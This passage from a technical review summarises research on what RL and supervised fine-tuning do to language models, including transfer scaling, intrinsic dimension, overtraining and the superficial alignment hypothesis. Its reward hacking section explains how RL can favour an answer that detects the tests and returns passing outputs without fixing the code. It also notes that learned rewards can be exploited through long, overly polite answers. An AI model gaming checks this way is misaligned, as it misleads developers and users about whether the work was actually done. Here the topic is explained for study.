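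Newer evidence suggests that much of the first-attempt gain owes little to new knowledge. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, sampling eight answers per problem under fixed token limits. Under tight limits, 82% of the change came from how often the model finished its answer within the limit. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from more frequent correct answers to problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong all eight times added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang then sampled more answers or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and confirmed a real difference in only 3.5% of them.

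All of those starting models had already learned long reasoning from stronger models, which may have left RL less to add. The 2.1-point limit also excludes problems where the starting model ran out of tokens. Counting these as unsolved raises the figure for the second version of ProRL to 6.7 points.

RL's effect on an answer can depend on very few tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model with 4 billion weights answer 120 competition problems, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model alone was right 10.0% of the time, the RL model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Making the base model's most likely answers even more likely did not help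 on these problems, so RL had changed a few choices that redirected the rest of the answer, rather than only strengthening the base model's existing preferences.

The best evidence that RL can add abilities comes from experiments that controlled what the model had seen before RL. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model on single steps of an artificial puzzle about replacing strings of symbols with shorter ones. They then rewarded it for reaching the right final symbol. On the two hardest levels, the step-by-step solution was too long for the 256-token limit, and the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several steps into one valid step.

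A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. At four difficulty levels with 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also used a combined step that training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 cases. The token limit had put these problems out of reach, so the experiment shows RL combining known steps into a shorter method, not inventing the steps.

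Several other results also suggest that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion weights to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the RL model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models on tasks that required looking up information in several steps. On the hardest group, the RL model did slightly worse than its starting model with one attempt but 4 points better with 64, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw. The training objective may matter too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed it and raised pass@k above the base model's in most settings tested, even at very large k.

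RL's effect on factual recall looks more like its effect on mathematics. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), RL made models much better at recalling facts in a few attempts, but their lead over the versions without RL shrank steadily as the number of attempts approached 256. RL had apparently made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they already contained.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL at different difficulties. On problems in the pretraining range, RL improved the first attempt but never pass@128. When they applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, pass@128 rose on those problems and on harder ones. RL also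 depended on whether pretraining had covered a problem's setting. When the problems moved to a different setting, such as from a zoo to a school, RL worked if 1% of the pretraining data had used the new setting but failed at 0.1% or less.

This pattern probably arises because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that contains no success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this explanation in a small artificial world where an agent had to learn to change course after its own failures. Whether the agent discovered the new behaviour during RL or only strengthened old habits depended on how many groups were likely to contain a success that used it. Above a threshold, the agent learned the behaviour and applied it across rules, since successes on any rule strengthened the same mechanism.

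RL has limits even when a model has the component skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that wrote simulations of bouncing objects could almost never combine skills in new ways before RL. After RL, it could do so 60 to 70% of the time, but it still failed at new kinds of motion.

So both camps are probably right about the tasks they studied. RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable on the kind of mathematics that is common in pretraining data. But when a task requires skills that the model has but rarely combines, RL can produce methods that the starting model would almost never write. Most of the evidence for these new methods comes from small models or narrow tasks, and it is unclear how much the effect contributes to the largest commercial models.

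### Reward hacking

A model can also earn a high reward in a way its developers never intended, which is called reward hacking. Suppose the prompt in the worked example asks the model to fix a faulty program, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass. A is a failed repair, B detects the tests and returns the outputs that pass them without fixing anything, and C is a real repair. At β = 0.5, RL raises the chance of B from 9.9% to 44.6%, but that of C only from 0.1% to 0.45%. The average reward more than quadruples, as the formula predicts. At β = 0.1, the model produces B 99% of the time. Training harder on the same reward can't fix this, because B and C both earn 1.

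Learned rewards can be exploited because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those people compared. RL searches for high scores, including any that the reward model gives by mistake. *Scaling Up RL* mentions needlessly long and superficially polite answers as typical results. Rafailov and colleagues give the reward model's limited reliability as one reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to answers on which the reward model is accurate. As the example shows, though, a penalty can't help much if the base model already tends to produce the cheat.

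Automatic checks close some of these gaps, but a check of the final answer ignores how the model got there. Abdulsalam and colleagues' reward accepted any properly formatted sequence that ended in the right symbol, even if the steps broke the puzzle's rules. Training with GRPO still produced few invalid steps, while a simpler method, fine-tuning the model only on its own successful answers, produced many. GRPO also learned from the failures, where invalid steps were more common. This protection would fail if an invalid shortcut succeeded more often than valid steps, because GRPO would then favour the shortcut.

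Developers can reward the steps as well as the result. Zhang, Neubig and Yue did this with their arithmetic problems and found less reward hacking and more accurate reasoning. They could do so because they had generated the problems and knew every correct step. Developers rarely have that knowledge for the open-ended work people give to assistants.

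## Why fine-tuning needs less data than training from scratch

InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 examples. A network with random weights couldn't learn to write English from that many, let alone follow instructions. Fine-tuning needs so few examples because it starts from pretrained weights, but this doesn't explain how much data pretraining saves or which properties of the weights are responsible.

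### Measuring the saving

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much data pretraining saves. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, some were pretrained on ordinary text, and some were pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. The team varied the amount of Python and stopped each run when the loss on held-out Python was lowest.

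For each pretrained model, they then worked out how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. The difference between that amount and the Python used in fine-tuning is the effective data transferred, D_T. If a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters does as well as one trained from scratch on 51 million, then D_T is 50 million characters. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

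D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and positions. For models pretrained on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, N^β is about 774 and (D_F)^α is about 9.7, so D_T is roughly 142 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their graph for this case, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two. The table also includes a larger fine-tuning set and the models pretrained partly on code, for which k was 210,000 and α was 0.096.

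| Python used in fine-tuning | D_T after pretraining on text | D_T after pretraining on text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million (470 times as much) | 545 million (1,800 times) |
| 3 million characters | 215 million (70 times) | 680 million (230 times) |

For models pretrained on text, ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, so the multiplier on the fine-tuning data falls steeply. Pretraining therefore helps most when target data is scarce. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T about as much as making the fine-tuning set a hundred times larger. When the amount of Python was small and fixed, larger models trained from scratch stopped improving, while larger pretrained models kept getting better.

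The pretraining text must have contained some Python, which could have inflated these figures. For the larger models, pretraining alone helped about as much as training on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The team therefore added that much Python to the text. If the Python already there had explained the whole effect, the addition should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose 4.5-fold. Most of the original effect must therefore have come from the non-Python text.

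The formula holds only while the target data is at most a tenth of what a model would need to get within about 1% of its best possible loss. The team tested only one target, Python, and measured only text prediction, so the numbers don't carry over to instruction-following or RL. They also reused training settings chosen for text. For a model the size of GPT-3, they estimated by extrapolation that pretraining on text would be worth 370 million characters of Python before any fine-tuning, but they call this speculative because it goes far beyond the sizes they tested.

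Later studies have refined this picture. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) summarizes this work as showing that the benefit of transfer is predictable but depends on the task. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea of effective data to mixtures, where examples from one field also count, with less weight, towards another. It predicts the loss with a power law that falls quickly over the first examples and then flattens. *ATLAS* (2025) found that scaling laws for multilingual models fit better when they include the measured transfer between individual languages.

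Developers usually train on a small fine-tuning set several times. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a paper on document search models, points out that earlier scaling laws in its field assumed a single pass through the data, so they couldn't predict when a model would start to overfit.

### Features that already exist

The simplest explanation for why fine-tuning needs less data is that a pretrained network already computes much of what a new task requires. Researchers call the properties of the text that a network detects internally "features"; one feature might respond to negative words, another to negation. A network trained from scratch to classify film reviews has to learn from the labels alone that "dreadful" is bad and that "not dreadful" is less so. A pretrained network has probably learned both already, and mainly has to learn how they relate to the labels.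 Features learned from English can even be useful for Python, because programmers often write comments and function names in English.

A pretrained network often starts fine-tuning with no lower loss than a randomly initialized one. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the loss of RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, at random and at pretrained weights on a range of language tasks. On several of them, the pretrained weights gave no lower loss before fine-tuning began. Nothing has connected the features to the task's labels at that point, so the advantage of pretraining appears only once training starts.

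### Few directions need to change

A pretrained model may also need only a small adjustment, in the sense that a few numbers are enough to specify it. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this by restricting how the weights could move:

θ = θ_0 + P z

Training adjusts only z, a list of d numbers. A fixed random projection P converts z into a change to all the model's weights, which is added to the fixed pretrained weights θ_0. With d = 1, the weights can move only along one random line. The researchers looked for the smallest d at which the model reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score, and used it as their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension.

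For the large version of RoBERTa, which has hundreds of millions of weights, 207 numbers were enough on MRPC, where the task is to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP, a similar task about questions with a hundred times as many examples, took 774. BERT-Base, the smallest model compared on these tasks, needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. These are upper limits because P is random, and a method that chooses its directions, as LoRA does, might need fewer.

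The researchers also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell steadily as pretraining went on, even though pretraining never used the tasks' labelled examples. Harder tasks had higher dimensions, and across a range of published models, dimensions tended to be lower for larger models.

A model with fewer numbers to adjust should need fewer examples, just as two points determine a straight line but not a complicated curve. With only 207 numbers to adjust, a model is less able to fit chance patterns in the training set. In the RoBERTa experiment, a lower intrinsic dimension went with better accuracy on new examples. But intrinsic dimension fell and accuracy rose as pretraining went on, so the correlation can't show that one caused the other.

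The 90% threshold is also more lenient than it looks. If full fine-tuning scores 85% on a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50%, the threshold is 76.5%. Reaching it takes only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing. The result is still striking, but it comes from classification tasks and doesn't establish that adjusting 200 numbers could turn a base model into an assistant. It also doesn't show whether the superficial alignment hypothesis is true, which is the claim that later training mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

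### Pretraining as a prior

Statisticians have a more general way to describe the saving. Many settings of the weights fit a small set of examples equally well, and most of them would fail on new examples. A learner that considers some settings more plausible from the outset needs less evidence to choose well. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies this prior, by moving the model away from weights that can't represent language. They use a known result, a PAC-Bayes bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

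average true error ≤ average training error + √[ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ]

The prior P is a probability distribution over the weights, chosen before seeing the n training examples, and Q is the distribution after training on them. The KL divergence between Q and P is the same distance measure used in the RL penalty, applied here to weights instead of answers. The less Q differs from P, the smaller the possible gap between training error and true error.

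Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training from scratch has a KL divergence of 10,000 and δ is 0.05. The square root is about 0.22 with 100,000 examples. If pretraining reduces the divergence to 100, about 1,120 examples give the same value.

The bound explains why a good prior would reduce the data needed, but it doesn't measure how good a prior pretraining provides. Song and colleagues offer indirect evidence on this. In one layer of a pretrained RoBERTa-large, 1% of the weights accounted for 99% of the size of the gradient, while the gradient was spread much more evenly in a model that had not been pretrained. They take this to mean that fine-tuning has to search only a small part of the space of weights, which would also explain the low intrinsic dimension. They built on this idea with a method that updates only the weights with large gradients, and it gave competitive results. However,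 gradient size is an imperfect guide to which weights matter, because it also depends on the scale of each weight.

### Proofs in simple networks

For networks much simpler than a language model, theorists can calculate the saving exactly. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study a target that is a weighted sum of s inputs out of a possible d. The learner has to find out which inputs matter and how much. Pretraining has already picked out some of the right ones, with the correct signs but not necessarily the correct sizes, and m remain to be found. If the data has no noise and pretraining picked no irrelevant inputs, the number of examples needed is at most of order

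s + m ln d

Each of the s relevant inputs adds to the data needed, because the network must still learn its size. Only the m missing ones carry the extra factor ln d, because the network must find them among all d candidates. With a million possible inputs, 100 relevant ones and 5 still missing, the expression comes to about 170. If all 100 were missing, it would be about 1,480. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so the ratio between these two figures is more informative than the figures themselves.

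Nothing in the training loss tells the network to keep the inherited inputs. It does so because of the way it stores each coefficient, as a product of two weights, u and v. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v to u. When both are close to zero, neither moves much, so a new input is slow to enter. An inherited input already has sizeable weights and can adjust at once. In the limit the researchers analyse, training selects, from all the solutions that fit the examples, the one with the lowest total of these charges:

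| Input with final coefficient b | Charge |
|---|---|
| New | \|b\| |
| Inherited, same sign as before | 0 |
| Inherited, sign reversed | 2\|b\| |

The same preference also preserves mistakes from pretraining, because keeping an irrelevant input that pretraining picked out carries no penalty. Each such input increases the number of examples required, and with noisy data some can remain after fine-tuning however many examples there are. Inputs inherited with the wrong sign are included in the m inputs that the network has to learn.

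Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove a similar result for a network that can form new features. The target is

y = Σ max(0, w_i* · x), for i = 1 to m + 1

where x is a list of d random numbers and each w_i* is a direction that the network must detect. Pretraining has found m of the directions perfectly. One hidden unit is left over, with very small weights that point in a random direction. The researchers prove that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn the last direction, however large m is. Learning all the directions from scratch would take at least on the order of m times d.

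The old features survive because the new one moves much faster. In this set-up, the output layer trains so fast that it is always at its best setting for the current hidden units. Each hidden unit then keeps its length and only turns, at a speed proportional to 1/length². A unit of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as a unit of length 1 with a similar gradient, so it can reach the missing direction before the others have noticeably moved. Meanwhile, the output layer adjusts the weights on the old features to make up for the missing one, and those weights return to their correct values as the new feature forms.

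This protection depends on how the network is trained. Boursier and Flammarion ran an experiment with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. Full fine-tuning at one learning rate for both layers fitted the examples almost perfectly, but it distorted the old features and did badly on new data. Training only the output layer left the old features intact but couldn't learn the new one. A much lower learning rate for the hidden layer avoided both problems, though it took longer. Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT had already used a version of this method, with smaller learning rates for lower layers.

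Rofin and colleagues found that keeping the learning rate low throughout fine-tuning protects a language model's general abilities. In a simple network like the one Declèves and colleagues study, a low rate also kept more of the pretrained features that the new task didn't need.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of a network's weights before pretraining affects what happens in fine-tuning. At some settings, the network reuses its old features with little change. At others, it readily picks out a small set of useful features, whether old or new. At still others, pretraining makes no difference. The researchers also prove that a network can't maximize both its preference for old features and its preference for using few features, so the best compromise depends on how much the pretraining and fine-tuning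 tasks share.

In theory, starting with smaller weights in the early layers gives a useful compromise. Anguita and colleagues tested this on an image-recognition network. They pretrained it on 98 classes of pictures and fine-tuned it on two others, across fifty random splits. Smaller early weights improved accuracy on new pictures, but not consistently across settings.

These proofs confirm that pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed, even for a task that requires something new. They don't explain how a language model acquires useful features, since Declèves and colleagues, like Boursier and Flammarion, assume the result of pretraining. Boursier and Flammarion also need the target features to be at right angles to one another and d to be at least of order m², because otherwise the new unit may start at a point from which training never brings it to its target. Nobody can yet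 count the features that a language model has or lacks for a given task, so the formulas can't predict how many examples a developer should collect.

### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining doesn't always help. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, the smallest models, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Some pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model their size could use well. The researchers call this ossification, and compare pretraining to a bad starting point from which the weights can't recover. They didn't check whether better training settings would fix it, and they note that large models may behave differently.

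Too much pretraining may make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even when target data is scarce. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an early Olmo model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and trained each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following than the 2.3-trillion-token copy, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It had dropped to the level of a copy with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

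Their explanation is that pretraining improves a model but also makes it more fragile. They pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise damaged models more if they had been pretrained longer. The improvement from extra pretraining outweighed this extra damage up to a point, after which the damage was greater. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped on some tasks, but on two of them very long pretraining still worsened performance on the task itself.

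They can derive the turning point for a simple linear network that learns its features one at a time, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives the noise something new to disturb, which raises the loss by at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of dimensions and γ is the size of the noise. The feature therefore does more harm than good if

σ < 2dγ²

With 100 dimensions and noise of size 0.05, a model does better without learning any feature weaker than 0.5. It learns weak features last, so the harm comes from the end of pretraining.

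Rofin and colleagues dispute the cause. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so the later copies of OLMo-1B had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens. Earlier theory suggests that the curvature of the loss, the usual measure of sharpness, rises during training until it levels off near 2 divided by the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth would allow ten times the sharpness. This fits the sudden rise in sharpness that Rofin and colleagues saw when the rate began to fall. If the number of tokens were the whole cause, sharpness should have started rising earlier.

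That is good evidence that the learning rate matters, but it doesn't fully answer Springer and colleagues. They had noticed the same problem with OLMo-1B, so they lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, and sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. However, the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

If the falling learning rate is the cause, developers could keep the rate constant. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights at a constant rate and compared them with models trained on the best of several schedules that lowered it. The constant-rate models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower on standard tests as base models, but 0.3 and 1.1 points higher after supervised fine-tuning. When the constant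 rate continued through midtraining, the gains were 0.8 and 1.1 points. These differences are small, and the 0.3 could easily be chance, but the reversal suggests that the base model with the best scores may not make the best assistant.

Another remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger weight decay in pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning, at every learning rate tested.

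It is unclear how many models in use have this problem. It appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or 2,500 per weight. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a version with 7 billion weights, but that model's 3 trillion tokens came to only about 430 per weight. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 had about 170. If the problem depends on this ratio, the models most at risk are small ones that companies train for a very long time to make them cheap to run. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight.

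## How much of the model fine-tuning changes

If a few thousand examples can turn a base model into an assistant, they may mainly bring out what the model learned in pretraining rather than teach it much. OpenAI suggested this when it wrote that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Researchers have tested the idea by measuring how scores change with the amount of fine-tuning and by comparing the internal workings of models before and after it.

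### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea's usual name and wording come from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, or training the model to be a good assistant, then teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

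LIMA is a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, fine-tuned without RL on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. The researchers took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. People compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

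In tests on a smaller LLaMA model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples barely changed the quality of the model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Using examples with more varied prompts and better answers did improve it. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns of test conversations. After the researchers added 30 example conversations and repeated the training, it failed in 1 of 46. The researchers argue that so few examples could only have brought out an ability the model already had.

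These results show that 1,000 good examples can produce answers that people like, but they are weaker evidence about the other effects post-training might have. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial models and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer. Their test prompts were also requests for things like advice, travel plans and stories, where good style matters a lot.

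### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks where software or a reference answer can settle what is right. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples and found that the score P, in percent, rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P = a · D^{1/b}

The formula score = a × D^(1/b) relates a model's percentage score to D, the number of fine-tuning examples. For Llama-3 with 8 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The formula gives 35.5% with 100 examples, 48.0% with 1,000 and 62.4% with all 7,500, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. The gain depends heavily on the task. For programming, b was 23.4, and ten times as many examples raised the score by only about a tenth. The formula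 can't hold indefinitely, because it puts the mathematics score above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples.

A second experiment tested preference judgments, the kind of evidence LIMA relied on. The team fine-tuned one copy of the Llama model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. The team then showed both sets of answers to GPT-4o with the judging instructions from the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. Preferences are therefore a poor way to find out what a model can do, though they aren't always misleading. On a set of two-step factual questions, the judge favoured the more accurate model.

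The team also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling with more examples and tracked the total number of mistakes more closely.

Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what counts as having an ability. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively", which are different outcomes. A base model that solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty arguably already has the ability. The debate over RL depends on the same question, but researchers there allow many attempts per problem, while these experiments scored only one.

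Their results also depend heavily on the base model. According to the fitted curves, Llama-3 with 70 billion weights needs only about 400 mathematics examples to perform as well as the 8-billion version does with 7,500.

### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of the disagreement on words like "knowledge" and "capabilities", which nobody had defined. They replace them with a length:

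C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

The program's length includes everything it needs except the model's weights, such as its own code, a prompt, training examples or the weights of an adapter. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model lets a short program do many useful tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

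Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones of three kinds. Some add a prompt to the model, some contain examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and some contain a finished LoRA adapter. The model compresses the text. A token that the model assigns probability p takes up −log₂ p bits, which is the prediction loss with a base-2 logarithm. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore add very little to the program. The bit count excludes standard software libraries and the work of finding the program, which may be considerable.

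On GSM8K, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The shortest successful programs mostly used prompts, and the script for adding a prompt takes about 3,700 bits, so the task description probably took only a few hundred bits. A similarly short program raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

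This works only if the model has been pretrained. On GSM8K, the best score any program got from the smaller Olmo 3 was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey rules such as avoiding commas, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The score with random weights was probably as high as 26.6% because even nonsense can obey some of those rules.

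The objection about rising scores is compatible with this framework, because the length of the program depends on the target score. The larger Olmo 3 needed 4,358 bits to reach 72.2%, but about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one photograph, to reach 78.4%. The last six points therefore required a program about 275 times as long, and programs much longer than that brought no substantial improvement.

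Post-training changed the length of the program needed to reach the best score more than it changed the score itself. The pretrained 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best result on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the results. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as a precise sense in which post-training brings out what a model already contains.

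That reading is open to doubt. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain the drop. The pretrained copies also appear to come from the end of the first training stage, before midtraining, so some of the change attributed to post-training may be due to midtraining. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, scored no higher than 58.4% on GSM8K before post-training, whatever program the researchers tried, but reached 82.8% afterwards.

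The measured lengths are also upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist. Reaching SmolLM3's best mathematics score before post-training took a program of 50 billion bits, about the size of a full new set of weights. The mathematics training data compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that contained the data and repeated the training exactly would be more than a thousand times shorter.

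The same comparison shows why counting changed weights is a bad way to measure what fine-tuning adds. Even at one bit per weight, a full fine-tuning update for SmolLM3 would take 3 billion bits, a hundred times as many as the data that produced it. The weights change together in ways that take little information to specify, which fits the low intrinsic dimension that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured. But a change that takes little information to specify can still have large effects, as a short instruction to answer every question falsely would.

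### Comparing models from the inside

At each position in the text, every layer of a transformer computes an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers commonly use these states in three ways to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the states to test whether a particular piece of information is present, such as whether a statement is true. In model stitching, they join the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other to find which layers carry a difference between the two. In activation patching, they copy the states at chosen positions from one model into the other and check whether the second model's behaviour changes as a result.

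*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of models small enough to understand completely. The team used a tool that writes a chosen program directly into a transformer's weights. One model built this way counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string. The team fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. The easy solution was to keep counting the old letter and add a constant.

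In this and similar tasks, the models often learned a small modification of that kind, which the team called a wrapper, on top of the old ability. The wrapper tended to sit in a few weights or neurons, and removing them restored the old behaviour. When a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost an ability, further training on some of the original data brought it back within a few gradient steps. The team saw the same in small transformers trained on artificial grammars, and found supporting evidence in models trained on simple children's stories.

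The study showed clearly how a model can keep an ability it no longer displays. Its setup made that result somewhat more likely, because it fine-tuned the models at learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, on tasks related to what they could already do.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a real language model, Llama-7B. They gave it a list of seven boxes and their contents and asked what was in one of them. They traced its answers to 72 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. One group of heads gathers information where the list mentions the box. Two more groups pass the box's position in the list, rather than its name or contents, to the end of the prompt, where a fourth group uses it to look up the object.

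The researchers then kept only these 72 heads active in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero, so the fine-tuned models still used the original mechanism. Copying the mechanism's states from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B also made Llama-7B more accurate, mainly because the fine-tuned model's information about position was better. But the original heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added, so the title's claim that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms explains only part of the gain. When Prakash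 and colleagues searched the arithmetic models again, they found 175 heads involved, including nearly all of the original 72.

Simple comparisons of internal states can understate how much fine-tuning changes a model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained a small Gemma model on four separate tasks and compared its internal states before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, stayed at 0.96 or above. Even at 0.96, the difference between two vectors of equal length is 28% as long as either one.

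Chopra then passed the same states through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The similarity of these features fell to 0.557 in a late layer after training on a reasoning task. Some of that drop may come from the autoencoder, which had learned its features from the model before this training and sets any feature below a threshold to zero. The starting model had already been through instruction training, so the result applies to further fine-tuning, not to the step from base model to assistant.

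### Representation and readout

Two models with similar internal states may still give different answers. A model may represent a fact, meaning that its internal states contain the information, and still not use it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) calls the step from internal states to answer the "readout" and tests whether post-training changes the representation, the readout or both.

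The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, most of them very unlikely to have been in any training data. The test covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. Laubrock reports a statistic, d′, which can be converted into how often a model leans more towards the answer "AI" for an AI text than for a human one. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower figure means that the model tends to lean more towards "AI" for the human text.

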